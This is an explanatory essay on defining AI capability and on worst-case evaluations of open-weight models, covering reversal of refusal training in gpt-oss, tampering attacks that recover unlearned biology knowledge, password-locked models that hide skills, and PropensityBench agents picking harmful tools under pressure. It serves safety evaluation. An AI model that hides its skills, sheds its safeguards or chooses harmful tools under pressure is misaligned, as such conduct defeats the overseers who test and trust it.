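On the first description, a capability is a fact about the weights. Two copies of the weights have the same capabilities even if one is on a company's server and the other is on a public website. Publishing the weights changes who can exploit those capabilities, and therefore the risk, but it doesn't give the model a new skill.

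The second description defines capability relative to an actor, a level of access and a budget, so the claim "This model can write an exploit" is incomplete unless it specifies all three. A third position is that evaluators should measure both quantities and report them under separate names.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a similar distinction between people's "narrow" abilities, which depend only on what a person is like internally, and their "wide" abilities, which also depend on the person's surroundings. A trained tennis player with no racket still has the narrow ability to serve but lacks the wide one. The first position treats a model's capabilities as narrow, while the second treats them as wide and counts the people who can reach the model as part of its surroundings.

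The same entry describes a family of theories on which someone can do a thing if they do it in some possible situation that meets a condition C. The first two positions fit this pattern but use different conditions, and the meaning of "can" doesn't determine which to use. For the first, C might be that someone has found a good prompt and left the weights alone. For the second, it's that a given actor has made whatever changes they have the resources to make.

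### Capability as a fact about the weights

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring skills between models, defines capability without mentioning any actor. A model *M* has a capability if its average score over a range of questions *q* and prompts *p* stays well above a baseline τ:

E[*m*(*M*; *q*, *p*)] ≥ τ.

Here *m* is the score on one question with one prompt, and E is the average. Small changes in wording must also make little difference. The paper calls a skill "latent" if prompting or steering can bring it out, and "absent" if the model needs training to acquire it.

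The definition doesn't specify a person or budget, but whether a model meets it can still depend on who chooses the prompts. A password-locked model meets the standard only if the prompts include the password, so the same skill may look latent to someone who knows the password and absent to someone who doesn't.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) identify a model with its weights and architecture, and treat prompts, sampling settings and content filters as background conditions. The simplest proposal they consider is that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of background conditions.

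The word "reliably" excludes a model that picks every token at random. Such a model could write a correct proof by luck, but we wouldn't say it could do mathematics. The proposal also allows for failures caused by bad conditions. Someone who can tell Ming vases from forgeries doesn't lose that ability when the lighting is poor. Psychologists call the ability "competence" and its successful use "performance", a distinction that *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* also adopts.

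However, a model can succeed reliably without using the skill in question. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34, the model will give the right answer without adding the numbers. Harding and Sharadin therefore say that a model has a capability if there are background conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it "tries".

By "tries" they mean that the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at the task. They suggest a test. A model that is trying to add should change its answer if someone changes 23 to 24, but not if someone only rewords the question. The model that always answers 57 fails the first half of this test. To measure a capability, an evaluator discards the outputs that aren't attempts and calculates the success rate on the rest.

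### What trying means for an unselected skill

This account works well for refusals. A stock refusal stays the same when the details of the request change, so it isn't an attempt. Harding and Sharadin argue that training on human preferences mostly leaves a model's harmful capabilities in place but reduces how often the model tries to use them, which would mean the training mainly changes the selection policy.

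Deliberately poor work is harder to classify. The password-locked programming models wrote code that suited the problem but was only as good as a much weaker model's. Because their answers changed with the problem, they would probably count as failed attempts under the test. The account still classifies these models correctly, because they succeed when the password is present, and its presence counts as a background condition. But suppose no prompt or sampling setting brings out an unselected skill, and the model's usual poor answers count as attempts. The account then implies that the model lacks the capability, even if training on a single example would restore it.

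In the 20-step example, whether the model counts as capable depends on how we describe the goal. If every output aimed at finishing the task is an attempt, the model tries on every run and almost never succeeds. If only the right strategy counts as an attempt, the model makes a complete attempt once in 10^60 runs and succeeds whenever it does.

Even for one step, rare attempts provide little evidence. An evaluator who sends 3,000 queries should see the model try the right strategy about three times. If all three attempts succeed, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is above 37%. Showing that it is above 99% would take about 300 successes without a failure, or about 300,000 queries. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions about skills that a model tries to use on only a narrow range of queries, and suggest examining its internal states in such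 cases.

Other philosophers doubt that trying can explain ability at all. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, points out that people also use "can" for things that can't try, as when they say a particle detector can detect the Higgs boson. Harding and Sharadin largely avoid this problem because their version of trying depends on what explains an output and doesn't require a mind.

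A second objection is harder to answer. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined someone with such a strong aversion to red sweets that they couldn't even try to take one. Perhaps they would succeed if they tried, but they still can't take one. Harding and Sharadin discuss a similar case, in which training works so well that no input ever leads a model to try to produce hate speech. It then seems natural to say that the training has removed the ability, even if the model would succeed if it tried.

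One possible repair requires a suitable action to be "practically available". For people, Kittle argues that a leading version of this repair fails, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that its proponents don't explain what makes an action available. For language models, Harding and Sharadin suggest judging availability by the probability that the model will take the action.

This gives evaluators something to measure, but not a yes-or-no answer. A strategy with a probability of 0.001 is available enough for someone who can easily check and retry each step, but of little use to someone with only one attempt. So when a skill is rarely used, even an account that starts from the weights may need to specify a person and their resources.

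### Whether fine-tuning removes a mask

Someone who trains away a model's refusals may be uncovering an ability the model already had, or making a different model that has it. Philosophers have long debated a similar question, usually with glass as the example. A fragile glass packed in foam won't break when struck, but most philosophers would say it is still fragile and the foam "masks" its fragility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) contrasts masks with "finks", which remove the property itself just when it would show. A glass that turned to steel whenever something was about to hit it would have a fink.

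A content filter outside the model is much like the foam. Harding and Sharadin say that if such a filter blocked every harmful output, the model would keep its general ability but lack the ability to produce those outputs when deployed with the filter.

Refusal training is a more difficult case because it changes the weights, so the mask would have to be part of the model. Lauren Ashwell's *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010) argues that masks can be internal, using the example of a poisonous berry whose skin nobody can digest. The berry is harmless if someone swallows it whole, but peeling it exposes poison that was already there. On this view, a model that always refuses could still have the ability to do what it refuses.

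Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, argue against using internal masks to explain how people follow rules. In their view, if a fairly permanent part of a person interferes with a disposition, the person doesn't simply have that disposition in masked form. For models, this suggests that a deeply trained refusal is part of what the model is, and that a model without it has different abilities.

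Training can uncover a skill a model already has or add a new one, and experiments can help show which happened. When Dombrowski and colleagues trained away refusals with 51 examples, the models' accuracy barely changed, so the training seems to have uncovered existing skills. Training a filtered model on the biology it had never seen is more like adding a new skill. Some cases fit neither description. ProRL usually failed even when given most of a correct solution, so it may have had no intact skill left to uncover.

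Harding and Sharadin treat any fine-tuned model as a second model. They see no difference in kind between fine-tuning an old model and training a new one that starts from the old one's weights. They also accept that fine-tuning with very little computing power is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. But the protein experiments suggest that teaching a model a new skill can take just as little computing power.

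Treating every change in the weights as a new model is also stricter than ordinary usage. A compressed copy has different weights, but its users would normally say they are running the same model.

### A definition of reachable performance

The relative view needs a quantity that evaluators can estimate. The notation here is new and doesn't come from any of the works discussed.

Let *M* be a model and *T* a task. An actor has a set of options *O*, containing everything that their access and expertise allow them to do with the model, such as writing a better prompt, sampling many times, fine-tuning or editing the weights. Each option *x* has a cost *c*(*x*), which includes the cost of running the model afterwards, and leads to an expected score *S*(*M*, *T*, *x*). Reachable performance within a budget *b* is

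*R*(*M*, *T*, *O*, *b*) = max { *S*(*M*, *T*, *x*) : *x* ∈ *O*, *c*(*x*) ≤ *b* }.

A model's capability relative to an actor is the highest score the actor can get from any option they have the resources to carry out, including using the model unmodified.

Wider access can't lower reachable performance at the same budget, provided that it adds options without removing any or making them more expensive. The actor then chooses from a longer list that includes everything on the old one. In symbols,

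if *O*₁ ⊆ *O*₂, then *R*(*M*, *T*, *O*₁, *b*) ≤ *R*(*M*, *T*, *O*₂, *b*).

Suppose the best prompt within an actor's budget gives a score of 0.5. If fine-tuning can achieve 0.8, reachable performance rises to 0.8. If fine-tuning achieves only 0.4, the actor can keep using the prompt, and reachable performance stays at 0.5. A larger budget can't lower it either, because the actor can still use any method the smaller budget allowed.

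The 20-step example shows how much access can matter. Suppose a query covers one step and costs one cent, and no better prompt exists. A training run costs $50 and raises the probability of the right strategy from 0.001 to 0.99. With a budget of $100, the chances of finishing the task are:

| Access | Actor can check every step | Actor can't check any step |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | 0.3% | about 10^−60 |
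| Queries and training | almost 100% | at least 82% |

The first actor can make 10,000 queries, which produce the right strategy ten times on average, but the task needs it 20 times. The second actor has 5,000 queries left after training and needs about 20. If the second actor can't check any step, one run succeeds 82% of the time, and voting among several answers at each step might do better.

Real budgets also include time, data and expertise, which are hard to convert into dollars, so *b* may have to be a list of limits.

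Reachable performance is the best result an actor could get from the options available to them. An evaluator's result is usually a lower bound on this, because it covers only the options the evaluator tried. Evaluators with more access can try more options. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update to an existing model, but that a significantly more capable release may call for grey-box access, partly because grey-box access allows better elicitation.

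### Objections to the relative view

If capability is defined relative to who can modify the model, every network seems capable of everything given a large enough budget. An actor who can afford to train a leading model could start from random weights, so a file of random numbers would count as capable of designing a vaccine. People don't ordinarily talk this way. For example, they don't call a rubber ball fragile just because it would shatter if someone made it cold enough.

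The answer is to compare the result with what the same budget achieves from another starting model, *M*₀:

*R*(*M*, *T*, *O*, *b*) − *R*(*M*₀, *T*, *O*, *b*).

The model could be compared with random weights or with the best model the actor could already get. For the person with $100 who can train, the 20-step model is far more useful than random weights, so the difference is close to the full score. For someone who can afford to build a leading model from scratch, the difference may be close to zero. Kane and colleagues used a similar comparison when they gave the same training to two models, only one of which had a hidden habit.

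The comparison also gives no credit for answers supplied in the prompt. If a user tells a model to say 57, a model that can follow instructions but can't add will do as well as one that can add, so the difference is zero. The comparison therefore excludes some of the same cases as Harding and Sharadin's "trying" condition, without requiring anyone to decide what counts as an attempt.

Reporting only the difference between a model's reachable performance and a comparison model's can mislead, though. If two equally dangerous models appear on the same day, neither adds anything to what the other offers, even though together they may have given people a dangerous new tool. Evaluators should therefore also report reachable performance itself and say which comparison model they used.

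Critics might also call any particular budget arbitrary. A $100 limit would separate a skill that costs $90 to bring out from one that costs $110, even though the two aren't very different. Evaluators can reduce this problem by reporting scores at several budgets, which shows how the skill improves with spending. If they need a single limit, they can base it on what the people they are worried about could spend.

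Everyday words often leave something similar unstated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "arsenic is poisonous" usually means poisonous to humans, and "poisonous" can refer to a different property when the subject is dogs or birds. Once the speaker specifies the animal, whether the substance is poisonous to it is a matter of fact.

Definitions based on the weights need cut-offs too. *The Master Key Hypothesis* uses a baseline τ, and Harding and Sharadin have to decide how often counts as "reliably". They accept that the answer depends on the capability, since even one situation in which a model produces hate speech, for example, might be a concern.

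Another objection is that a model whose weights haven't changed for two years could become more capable because someone published a better training method. That sounds wrong, and a defender of the first position can say more naturally that people have discovered what the model could do all along.

The relative view can distinguish two versions of reachable performance. The first is what the model can do under any possible method, which is impossible to measure and doesn't change when someone invents a new method. The second is what it can do under the methods known on a given date, which changes when a new method lets people do things with the model that they couldn't do before. When Le and colleagues found a better way to edit a model's internal activity, the locked models they tested stayed the same, but more people could have used the hidden skills without training the models.

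Evaluators should therefore date their results. If a model stays on its owner's servers, they can repeat the tests when methods improve, and the owner can respond. Once the weights are published, the owner can't recall the copies, so the decision to publish has to allow for methods that don't exist yet.

The level of access also doesn't determine the result by itself. In the example, a patient user with query-only access who can check each step has a 95% chance of finishing the task for $280, while someone who downloads the weights but can't afford the hardware to run them gets nothing from them. This is consistent with the rule that wider access can't lower reachable performance, because it assumes the downloader can still use the hosted version at the same price. If the developer closed that service when it published the weights, some people would lose the only version they could afford.

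This is a reason to reject any definition that mentions access without specifying the actor and the budget. Even if anyone can download a model, evaluators still have to ask who can afford to use it.

### What separate names would settle

One objection to the relative view has no full answer. A model can become more capable when its owner posts the file online, even though the file hasn't changed. Some properties do depend on surroundings, and a town can become less vulnerable because someone builds a wall around it. But people normally use "capability" for something that belongs to the model, and they have good reasons to want such a word. For example, a researcher studying what a training method does to a model needs a measure that doesn't change with the price of computing power.

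Harding and Sharadin distinguish "this model is able to do X" from "this user is able to do X using this model". They note that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model that couldn't create it alone. They leave claims about what users can do to other work, but reachable performance is essentially a way to measure this. Someone who thinks capability belongs to the weights can therefore accept everything the relative view implies about users and object only to using the word "capability" that way.

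The best argument for reporting the skill in a model's weights separately from the score each group can reach is that evaluators don't have to agree on what "capability" means. An evaluator could report that a model has a certain skill in its weights, and that a professional team with open weights and $10,000 could reach a score of 0.8, while a customer with query-only access and the same budget could reach 0.1.

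Even with separate names, people still have to choose which number to act on. Reachable performance is the better choice for decisions about misuse, because the harm depends on what someone can get the model to do. A company that looks only at the weights may treat a well-protected hosted model as if it were as dangerous as a published one. It may also underestimate what people could do with a published model if it looks only at how the model responds to ordinary requests. The main drawback of reachable performance is that the rating stops being valid when access changes, so a company that rates a model for query-only access should also estimate what would happen if someone stole the weights.

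### Where nobody modifies the model

Reachable performance is the best result that someone can get by working at it. It's a poor guide to what happens when nobody is trying to get a particular result, as when a business gives an AI agent a routine job. In such cases, the model's propensity is what matters.

*PropensityBench*, a benchmark from November 2025, tests propensity in agents that can use software tools. Each scenario offers a safe tool and a harmful one, both described to the agent as able to complete the task. The tools are simulated, so the agent only has to choose one and doesn't need to know how to carry out a cyberattack or make a dangerous substance. This separates propensity from skill more cleanly than a test in which a model might avoid the harmful method because it can't carry it out.

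The scenarios include warnings to the agent about the consequences of using the harmful tool. When the agent uses the safe tool, it gets an error message about a fault in the software behind the tool. The researchers then add six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline, a shortage of resources or a threat to the agent's own survival. Pairing each of the 979 scenarios with each kind of pressure gives 5,874 tasks.

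The propensity score summarises how readily a model chooses harmful tools. Under pressure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0%, the highest among the models the researchers highlight. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% when the harmful tools' names suggested harm and 59.3% when the names sounded harmless. In one example, the researchers replaced a name that mentioned forced "privilege escalation" (gaining more control over a computer system than one should have) with one about enabling direct access to logs, but kept the tool's function and the warnings about it the same.

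The high scores don't show how often these models would cause harm in normal work. The safe tool never works, so the agent must either cause harm or leave the task unfinished, whereas real tasks usually offer other options. The comparison between tool names is more informative because only the names differ. It shows that a model's behaviour can change greatly even when no one modifies its weights or attacks it.

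The same applies to most people who use open weights. Suppose a hospital downloads a model and runs it unchanged as an agent that manages its records. The hospital could retrain the model but doesn't plan to, so it gets whatever the existing selection policy produces. It needs to know whether its agent will bypass access controls when a tool fails, and it can't learn that from an estimate of what a hostile team could train the model to do. It also won't benefit from a useful skill that the model uses only once in 1,000 attempts. If it downloads a version that someone else has fine-tuned, it needs to know how that version behaves, because the original developer's tests may no longer apply.

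## How do evaluators estimate what others could train a model to do?

A developer about to publish a model's weights has to estimate what others could train the model to do, whereas a hospital that runs the model unchanged needs to know its propensities. The most direct way to make this estimate is a worst-case evaluation, in which evaluators modify the model to make it as good as they can at a dangerous task, then test the result. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss, an open-weight reasoning model, in August 2025.

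### Why testing the released model was not enough

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI tested the larger of its two gpt-oss models in the form it planned to release, and found it below High in all three areas the policy covers: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research.

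That finding depended partly on refusals. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while human experts scored about 20%. That score is no evidence of whether the model could answer correctly, and refusals are easy to remove with further training.

Developers of open models often estimated misuse risk by counting how many unsafe requests a model refused. Wallace and colleagues object that this measures the released version, while a determined attacker would use an altered one. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that Meta's reported safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release did not include tampering with the models.

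### The adversary OpenAI assumed

Any such estimate assumes an adversary budget, meaning the money, computing power, data and expertise that a misuser has. OpenAI imagined a technically skilled team that had good software for reinforcement learning, could collect data on dangerous subjects, and could spend a seven-figure sum in dollars on computing. Even $1 million is 5,000 times the $200 it took to undo Llama 2-Chat's safety training, so the study covers much more than the cheap removal of refusals. The imagined team could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Excluding teams that could makes sense when deciding whether to release the model, because they would gain little from it.

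OpenAI's own researchers acted as this team, using the software that trains the company's commercial reasoning models, and some of the biology data took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have. Their result therefore probably overestimates what most real attackers could achieve. It could still underestimate what a very capable attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and patchy, that they gave the model only simple tools, and that they did not try restoring the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out.

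Someone else might also pay for the training. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study for OpenAI and gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the new weights. An attacker could then start from the improved model for free. OpenAI's threat model and METR's review both left this case out.

### Removing refusals and adding skill

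Wallace and colleagues used two separate kinds of training. To remove refusals, they gave gpt-oss more reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell close to zero, and it kept its general abilities.

They then tried to make the model better at biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it to search the web as it reasoned and gave it specialist material, including laboratory procedures with planted mistakes for it to find. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text.

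A copy of gpt-oss changed only so that it no longer refuses requests shows roughly what the model could already do. If training on the subject improves performance further, it might have brought out skill the model already had or taught it new skill. The study doesn't separate these possibilities, and it doesn't need to if the aim is to estimate what an attacker could get the model to do.

### Biology results

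Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing. The table compares the fully trained version with human experts, OpenAI's closed model o3, and three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Expert score | Against experts | Against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | Level with all three |
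| Obscure practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Below | One point above | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36% | Below | Below | Above all three |

The altered model wrote about biological threats better than the experts in the comparison, but it was worse than experts at working out why an experiment failed. Asking it the same question many times and taking the most common answer did not help. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on these tests, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

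OpenAI used o3 for comparison. It had already judged o3 to be below High, so a model that generally scored lower should be below High too. This reasoning works only if the judgement about o3 was right and the tests cover what matters. The margin may also have been small, since METR describes o3 as close to the threshold. By then OpenAI was treating its ChatGPT Agent product as High in biology.

### Hacking results

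Training improved hacking much less. On professional-level challenges that the researchers had kept out of the training data, the score rose by less than the margin of error and ended three points below o3's, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI also built five simulated networks for the models to attack. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed an attack without hints, even with 12 attempts on each network.

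The released gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could add nothing. Browsing added little, because the trained model did not try to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful in only 4%. Most of its failures came from misjudging time limits, making mistakes with its tools and giving up on promising approaches too early, which had little to do with security. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on long tasks of this kind before release, which probably left little unused skill for a few hundred exercises to bring out.

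The team also had gpt-oss imitate another model's successful solutions and, separately, had it choose the best of several possible next steps. Neither added more than four points. To estimate how far repetition alone could go, they adapted the pass@k formula:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α).

The exponent α accounts for attempts that tend to fail in the same way. When α is 1, this is the usual formula for independent attempts. If α were 0.5, 100 attempts would count as only 10 independent ones. The researchers estimated from their best-fitting curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker looking for flaws in downloaded source code could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

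### The effect of filtering biology data

OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pre-training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To test whether this made a difference, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had about twice as much biology in its pre-training. They removed refusals from both models in the same way. The two did about equally well in biology, so the cut had no visible effect.

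This is compatible with the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, in which filtering did remove knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every document on their subject, whereas a model trained on half the texts in a field can still encounter most of the field's facts. The comparison with o4-mini is also loose, because the two models differ in other ways. Wallace and colleagues suggest that if removing the data made so little difference, attackers may not gain much quickly by adding it back, but they did not test this.

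### How marginal risk entered the decision

OpenAI also considered marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that from existing tools. It emphasized this more than it had for earlier models because it could do little to intervene once the model's weights were public.

OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better. While the study was under way, other companies released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. With these included, no open model was consistently the best at biology, and OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do. That conclusion depended a good deal on timing, because the new models had raised the standard of comparison without any change to gpt-oss.

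The comparison was also uneven because OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but not the competing models, as it lacked the capacity to retrain them all. Instead, it used specially written prompts and repeated sampling to get past their refusals. As a partial check, it tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

OpenAI estimated what gpt-oss could do with further training, but assessed the other models without it. Further training would probably have raised the other models' scores too, so the study probably overstates what gpt-oss added. This errs on the side of caution for a company deciding whether to publish a model, but it also makes the open models that people could already download look safer than they were.

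Even an accurate marginal comparison can mislead over a series of releases. Suppose models become dangerous at a score of 100 and the best open model scores 70. If each new release raises the record by three points, every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet the tenth release reaches 100. Wallace and colleagues warn of this kind of drift and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

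### What METR's review covered

OpenAI asked outsiders to review its method but not to repeat the experiment. It explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for training on this scale. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang saw unpublished details of the work and made 22 recommendations between them, and OpenAI acted on 11.

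METR submitted 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It had to limit them to changes OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and it did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

Several of its points concerned ProtocolQA, the test about errors in published laboratory procedures. o3 had beaten OpenAI's expert benchmarks on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so the classification of gpt-oss might depend on this one test. An early version of the test had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and tested all the models again. OpenAI also added the procedures with planted mistakes to the training data, because METR had asked for material closer to the test, and explicitly stated its assumptions about the adversary.

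OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. METR considers five of the six urgent recommendations implemented and one only partly addressed. METR had asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not reveal them or the reasoning behind them.

Without those thresholds, readers can't tell which expert score a model has to beat. On the multiple-choice test of obscure practical knowledge, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert's score of 63%, but none beat the 80% obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question. Either score could serve as the threshold, and they lead to opposite conclusions. METR could therefore check how hard OpenAI had tried to bring out the model's skills, but not how close the results came to High.

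OpenAI also turned down the reviewers' proposal to measure how much an open model could add by answering the questions that closed models refuse. It replied that closed models rarely refuse the harmless stand-in questions in most of its tests, so the comparison would show little about real malicious requests. That may be right, but the risk from people using open and closed models together remains unmeasured.

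METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its report. METR says its conclusions did not change, though at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between a draft of the study and the published version.

### Altering a model to predict what prompts can do

Testing altered models can also help evaluators understand models that no outsider will retrain. Che and colleagues studied this with unlearning, which is further training that tries to remove a subject a model has learned. They applied eight unlearning methods for hazardous biology to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved copies at eight stages of each. They also included one model published by other researchers, for a total of 65 models.

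They attacked each model in 11 ways. In five, they searched for inputs that would bring the knowledge back. In the other six, they changed the model itself by training it, deleting some of its weights or disturbing its internal activity. The table shows scores on a four-option biology test, where guessing earns about 25%, for the best copy from four of the methods. The last column shows scores on a general conversation test with a maximum of 1.

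| Method | No attack | Best attack through inputs | Best attack that changes the model | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

The best attack through the rerouted model's inputs gained only two points, so evaluators who tested it only that way would have thought the knowledge was gone. Changing the model gained 40 points. The training attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and a single step gained over 25 points against six of the eight methods. Because the attacks used so little training, most of the recovered knowledge must already have been in the weights. Tamper attack resistance withstood the attacks better, but it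 left a model whose writing was often not fluent.

The team then asked whether attacks that change a model can show how well it would resist prompts that nobody has found yet. They used the five input attacks as stand-ins for these unknown prompts. The better of two training attacks did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. As a harder check, staff of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used an input attack whose details they kept from the rest of the team. Training matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models.

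Training therefore usually gave a cautious estimate, but not a guaranteed upper limit. Someone with the weights could also use the input attacks, perhaps on a retrained model, so evaluators should take the higher of the two scores and also test the methods together.

When deleting weights or training on ordinary Wikipedia text brought back a lot of knowledge, input attacks tended to as well, although the relationship was weaker for UK AISI's attack. These milder changes were less useful for setting an upper limit on what input attacks could recover. Che and colleagues also used the results of four attacks to predict how well the most successful input attack would do. The correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four included attacks that change the model. Three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation in the success of the 11 attacks, so an evaluator short of time could probably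 leave some out.

All these models descend from one small original, and most are successive copies from the same few training runs, so they count as far fewer than 65 independent trials. Che and colleagues also tested how well nine models from the same family resisted harmful requests. Training attacks again tended to do better than input attacks, but nine models were too few to establish a reliable correlation.

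### Why evaluators need more access than users

Evaluators have a reason to ask for fine-tuning access even if they are worried only about people sending text to a hosted model. A small team can't try all the prompts that millions of users will think of, and training can replace some of that search. Che and colleagues compare this to designing a building for several times its expected load. In their experiments, the attacks that changed the model took less computation than the leading input attacks.

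The 66% result should be reported with the kind of access it assumes. If a company kept the rerouted model on its own servers, the attacks Che and colleagues tried would get customers only to 28%, so 66% would greatly overstate what they could get from it. It would be a much better estimate of what someone who stole the weights could get.

Future users of an open-weight model will be able to train it, so evaluators need to be able to train it too. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, UK AISI calls worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning a crucial step for open-weight releases. It considers audits with full access to the model and careful choice of training data the two most important techniques for managing these risks. Auditors need access before release if their findings are to influence the decision to publish the weights.

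Even for a model that stays closed, evaluators can miss a weakness if they see only what customers see. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of a closed OpenAI model before its release in November 2026. OpenAI supplied several versions, including one without any biological safeguards. With its normal protections in place, the model refused every request in a test about evading screening. But an early version rarely refused once OpenAI switched off the separate filters around the model. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI provided an updated version that refused every request even with the filters off. A customer would have seen refusals throughout and could not have known that the early version's refusals depended almost entirely on the filters.

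### Worst-case tests of other open models

Few developers have published anything like the gpt-oss study. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most-downloaded families of open models from January to October 2025, one from each developer. Only OpenAI's documentation reported tests of altered versions. Other developers may have run such tests without describing them.

The closest counterpart from 2026 comes from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a fine-tuning study of the models' worst-case capabilities, along with internal tests and tests by four outside organisations. One of them, FAR.AI, tried to bring out dangerous skills in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects.

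Thinking Machines Lab concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Like OpenAI, it relied on this comparison, but it did not treat it as sufficient and also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle several kinds of media, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful skills easier to use. Wallace and colleagues had looked only at test scores, a limitation they acknowledge.

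Some recent government work tests a safeguard instead of a particular company's release. For example, UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) assesses data filtering in protein models.

When evaluators do test altered models, they often use different attacks and measures, which makes their results hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of attacks, including fine-tuning on harmless data, and measures both harmfulness and general ability afterwards. Measuring general ability would reveal the damage done by a defence like tamper attack resistance, which protects hazardous knowledge by ruining much of the rest of the model. Shared toolkits like this and the earlier Safety Gap Toolkit make basic tests easier to repeat, but they don't supply the specialist data or the seven-figure computing budget that OpenAI assumed. A better-funded team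 could therefore still overcome the defences of a model that passes.

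## Which level of access do company frameworks and laws assume?

OpenAI decided for itself that its gpt-oss researchers should imitate a team with a seven-figure budget, and most developers of open models have documented no such test. Industry frameworks and laws could make these choices less arbitrary by specifying whether evaluators should test the system customers will use, a version that doesn't refuse, or a model the evaluators have retrained. Evaluators also need to know whose modifications to imitate, how much those people could spend, and which later changes call for a new test. Most current rules specify at least partly which version to test, but almost none sets a budget.

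### One framework with two standards

Tse and colleagues give the clearest answer in their framework for open-weight models whose dangerous skills match or nearly match those of the best models available. They want assessors to judge an open model by what a well-resourced actor could get it to do by fine-tuning it, and a closed model as its provider runs it, because only a closed model's provider can filter requests and shut down accounts.

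The framework's four tiers, from lowest to highest, are ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. Skilled developers depend on public tools for fine-tuning and editing, while professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors also have proprietary data, and money and computing power comparable to those of a model developer's own team.

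None of the tiers specifies a budget, so two assessors could both claim to have imitated a well-resourced actor after one spent $1 million and the other $50 million. An actor in the top tier is also richer than the adversary OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss, and might be able to build a comparable model without the release. Tse and colleagues partly address this by also asking assessors to compare the model with existing tools and closed models.

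A company that hosts its model can choose which actors get access, but publishing the weights gives access to all four tiers. Tse and colleagues therefore also recommend lower thresholds for open release. A capability that would be acceptable behind a provider's controls may be too dangerous once the weights are public.

It is unclear how a lower limit for open models fits with testing a fine-tuned version. Suppose a closed model counts as dangerous if it scores 80 as deployed, and the limit for open models is 55. An open model scores 35 as released and 60 after the best available fine-tuning. It passes if assessors compare its fine-tuned score with 80 or its released score with 55, but fails if they compare its fine-tuned score with 55.

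The framework recommends both adjustments without giving numbers or explaining how to combine them. A somewhat lower limit makes sense even after fine-tuning tests, because publication also brings in more users and ends the developer's monitoring. But assessors count the same risk twice if they lower the limit because fine-tuning might reveal more skill and also measure that skill by fine-tuning the model.

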